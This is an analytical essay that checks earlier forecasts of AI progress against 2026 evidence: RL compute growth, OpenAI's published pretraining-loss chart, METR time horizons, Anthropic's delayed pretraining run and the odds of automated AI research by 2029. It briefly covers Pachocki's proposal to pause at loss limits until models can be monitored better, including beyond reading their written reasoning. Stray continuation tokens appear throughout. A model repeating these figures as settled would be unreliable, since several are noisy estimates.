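### RL growth after GPT-5

No lab has published the RL compute of a 2026 flagship, so Epoch's second forecast can only be tested indirectly. GPT-6 Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5. If RL compute had kept growing tenfold every four months, Astra's RL training would have used about 1,800 times as much compute as GPT-5's.

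Under Epoch's lowest assumption, GPT-5's RL training used 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An 1,800-fold increase would bring that to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even if OpenAI had used all 100,000 chips for RL for 120 days, it would have reached only about a fortieth of that total. RL compute could therefore have grown at most about 43-fold, or tenfold every eight months. If GPT-5's RL used more compute than the lowest assumption, the growth since then was slower still.

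The estimate is wrong if OpenAI ran much of GPT-6's RL on other chips, though it would have needed several million of them to maintain the earlier growth rate. Epoch was right that the growth could not last, and the growth probably slowed before the year in Epoch's forecast ended.

### OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss

Until November 2026, outsiders had no measurements of OpenAI's pretraining loss. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published a chart of the company's losses since GPT-3.5. The figures are log-perplexities, or average loss per token. OpenAI measures them on a fixed snapshot of its own code kept out of its training data, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. Code is more predictable than ordinary text, so the losses are far lower than those in the Chinchilla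 calculations.

Microsoft then gave a figure for its own MAI-2 base, using the same test data and tokenizer, and placed the model close to the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

| Base model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
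| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2, close to GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.82 | 44% |
| The model that began solving major open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range in which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The most important part of the chart for Greenblatt's argument is from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads the chart as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 is the exception, with a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5. Losses start falling again with GPT-5.3, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is large.

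This is the best evidence yet for the first step of Greenblatt's inference. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5, so if GPT-5.2's base was hardly better than GPT-4's, GPT-5's base is very unlikely to have been substantially better. The flat line also makes it more likely that GPT-5 reused an old base, since a new one trained with newer data and methods should have had a visibly lower loss.

The chart also supports the second step, that OpenAI could have built something better. By this measure, GPT-4.5's base was already about as good as the one OpenAI sold widely in April 2026. That large run had lowered the loss, so OpenAI must have decided against building GPT-5 on it because of cost, time or usefulness.

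Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. Some of those investments must date from 2025, when GPT-5 was new, which agrees with Mark Chen's account of rebuilding OpenAI's pretraining from about June of that year. This makes it less likely that OpenAI had concluded pretraining was nearly exhausted, although the company could still have believed that additional money was better spent on RL.

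The Next Web's description of GPT-5.5 fits the chart less well. If the losses began to fall with GPT-5.3, OpenAI had improved its base before the supposed first full retraining. OpenAI may have trained an older base further on new data, as it did for GPT-4.1, or the description may be wrong.

Some of the flatness may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer puts 5% more text into each token, a loss of 0.91 with it is equivalent to about 0.87 with the old one, a difference large enough to hide a real improvement. Comparisons among models released after the change don't have this problem. Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out. A company's own code is also a narrow test, because a base model could have learned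 a good deal about medicine or law without predicting that code any better.

### A proposed limit and a postponed run

Pachocki published the chart to support his proposal that the leading developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. None of them would cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. One advance he has in mind is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named neither a first limit nor a date, and that Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove accuracy.

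The proposal makes little sense unless further pretraining will produce much more capable models. Pachocki argues that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that RL and other techniques draw out what the base already contains. OpenAI's history only partly supports him, because the company created its reasoning models while its losses were almost flat. He concedes that the measure misses such advances. He also warns that as losses approach their unknown minimum, progress will look slower but each small gain will matter more.

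The other sign that month came from Anthropic. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he described six weeks as substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart. If a new base mattered little, Amodei would have less reason to see the delay as a sacrifice.

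The announcement was also good publicity, and outsiders can't check either date. But Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of Anthropic's motives, points out that the company had disclosed the delay a month earlier in its filing to sell shares. In the filing, Anthropic referred to pretraining "a new frontier base model" and listed the delay among the risks to investors. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The filing is more convincing than the announcement because a false statement in it carries legal risk. It shows that Anthropic plans another base, but not how much compute that will take.

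### Time horizons since GPT-5

For the first few months after August 2025, Greenblatt's 170-day doublings were close to what METR measured. The table starts from GPT-5's horizon, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives as about three hours. This is higher than the original estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes, probably because METR later moved to a larger set of tasks.

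| Model | Time after GPT-5 | METR's 50% horizon | 170-day doublings from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 months | about 5 hours | 4.7 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 months | about 6 hours | 5.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 months | about 12 hours | 6.3 hours |

METR's measurement of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is too uncertain to establish a break from the trend. The estimated time horizon amounts to two doublings in six months, or one every 91 days, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 6.3 hours that Greenblatt's rate implies. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." The model could do some of the hardest tasks METR had, so few tasks were left to show where its abilities stopped.

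Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took the result seriously anyway. In January she had guessed the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Horizons at 80% reliability are shorter, so METR's tasks still cover them. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Opus 4.5's was only slightly longer, at 27 minutes in the first measurements, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The preview version of Claude Mythos, which METR added to its results on 8 May 2026, reached 4 hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

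If the 80% horizon had doubled every 170 days, it would have been about 76 minutes by then and would not have reached 4 hours until February 2027. The measured increase implies a doubling every 84 days. The change of task set may have inflated that increase, but if it raised GPT-5's 80% horizon in the same proportion as its 50% horizon, the doubling time is still only about 95 days.

On this evidence, Greenblatt's forecast was too slow by close to a factor of two. The exact factor is hard to determine because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5 by September. In November, METR's researchers reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

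OpenAI's models also test Greenblatt's worry that RL on an unchanging base would bring diminishing returns. Lee puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, so the horizon had grown 45-fold by GPT-5, while OpenAI's loss on code barely moved. It then roughly doubled again in the four months to GPT-5.2. These figures show no sign of a slowdown, though the later ones are noisy. OpenAI began releasing better bases soon afterwards, so nobody can tell how much longer RL on the old one would have kept bringing such gains.

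### The chance of automated research by 2029

It is too early to judge a 15% forecast for an event more than two years away, but some of the reasons behind it can be checked. Greenblatt gave only a 25% chance that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, because task length would have to double every 96 days. Progress up to Mythos was about that fast or slightly faster. Starting from 4-hour tasks in May 2026, doubling every 112 days would be enough.

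METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's central finding that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR judged that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level and AI accounted for more than half of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to at least 1.45 times that level. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

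Both results suggest that the earlier estimate of 25% was more accurate than 15%. The mistake has little bearing on the claim about GPT-5's base, since GPT-5 was not the main reason for the update. It does show that predicting the next two years from that year's pace was risky.

Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate how close automation is. On real tasks at Google, AI agents were 80% reliable only on work that would take a human up to about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the limit was 16 minutes after Naam's adjustments. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 to 41 times as long. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, two economists Naam cites, found that higher spending could explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic.

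Greenblatt's 170-day forecast was about METR's tasks or similar ones, so the companies' figures do not make it correct. They matter more for the 2029 estimate, because automating research requires the messy work that METR's tasks leave out. Greenblatt had allowed for this in 2025: he expected more than a year to pass between AI reliably completing month-long benchmark tasks and fully automating research engineering.
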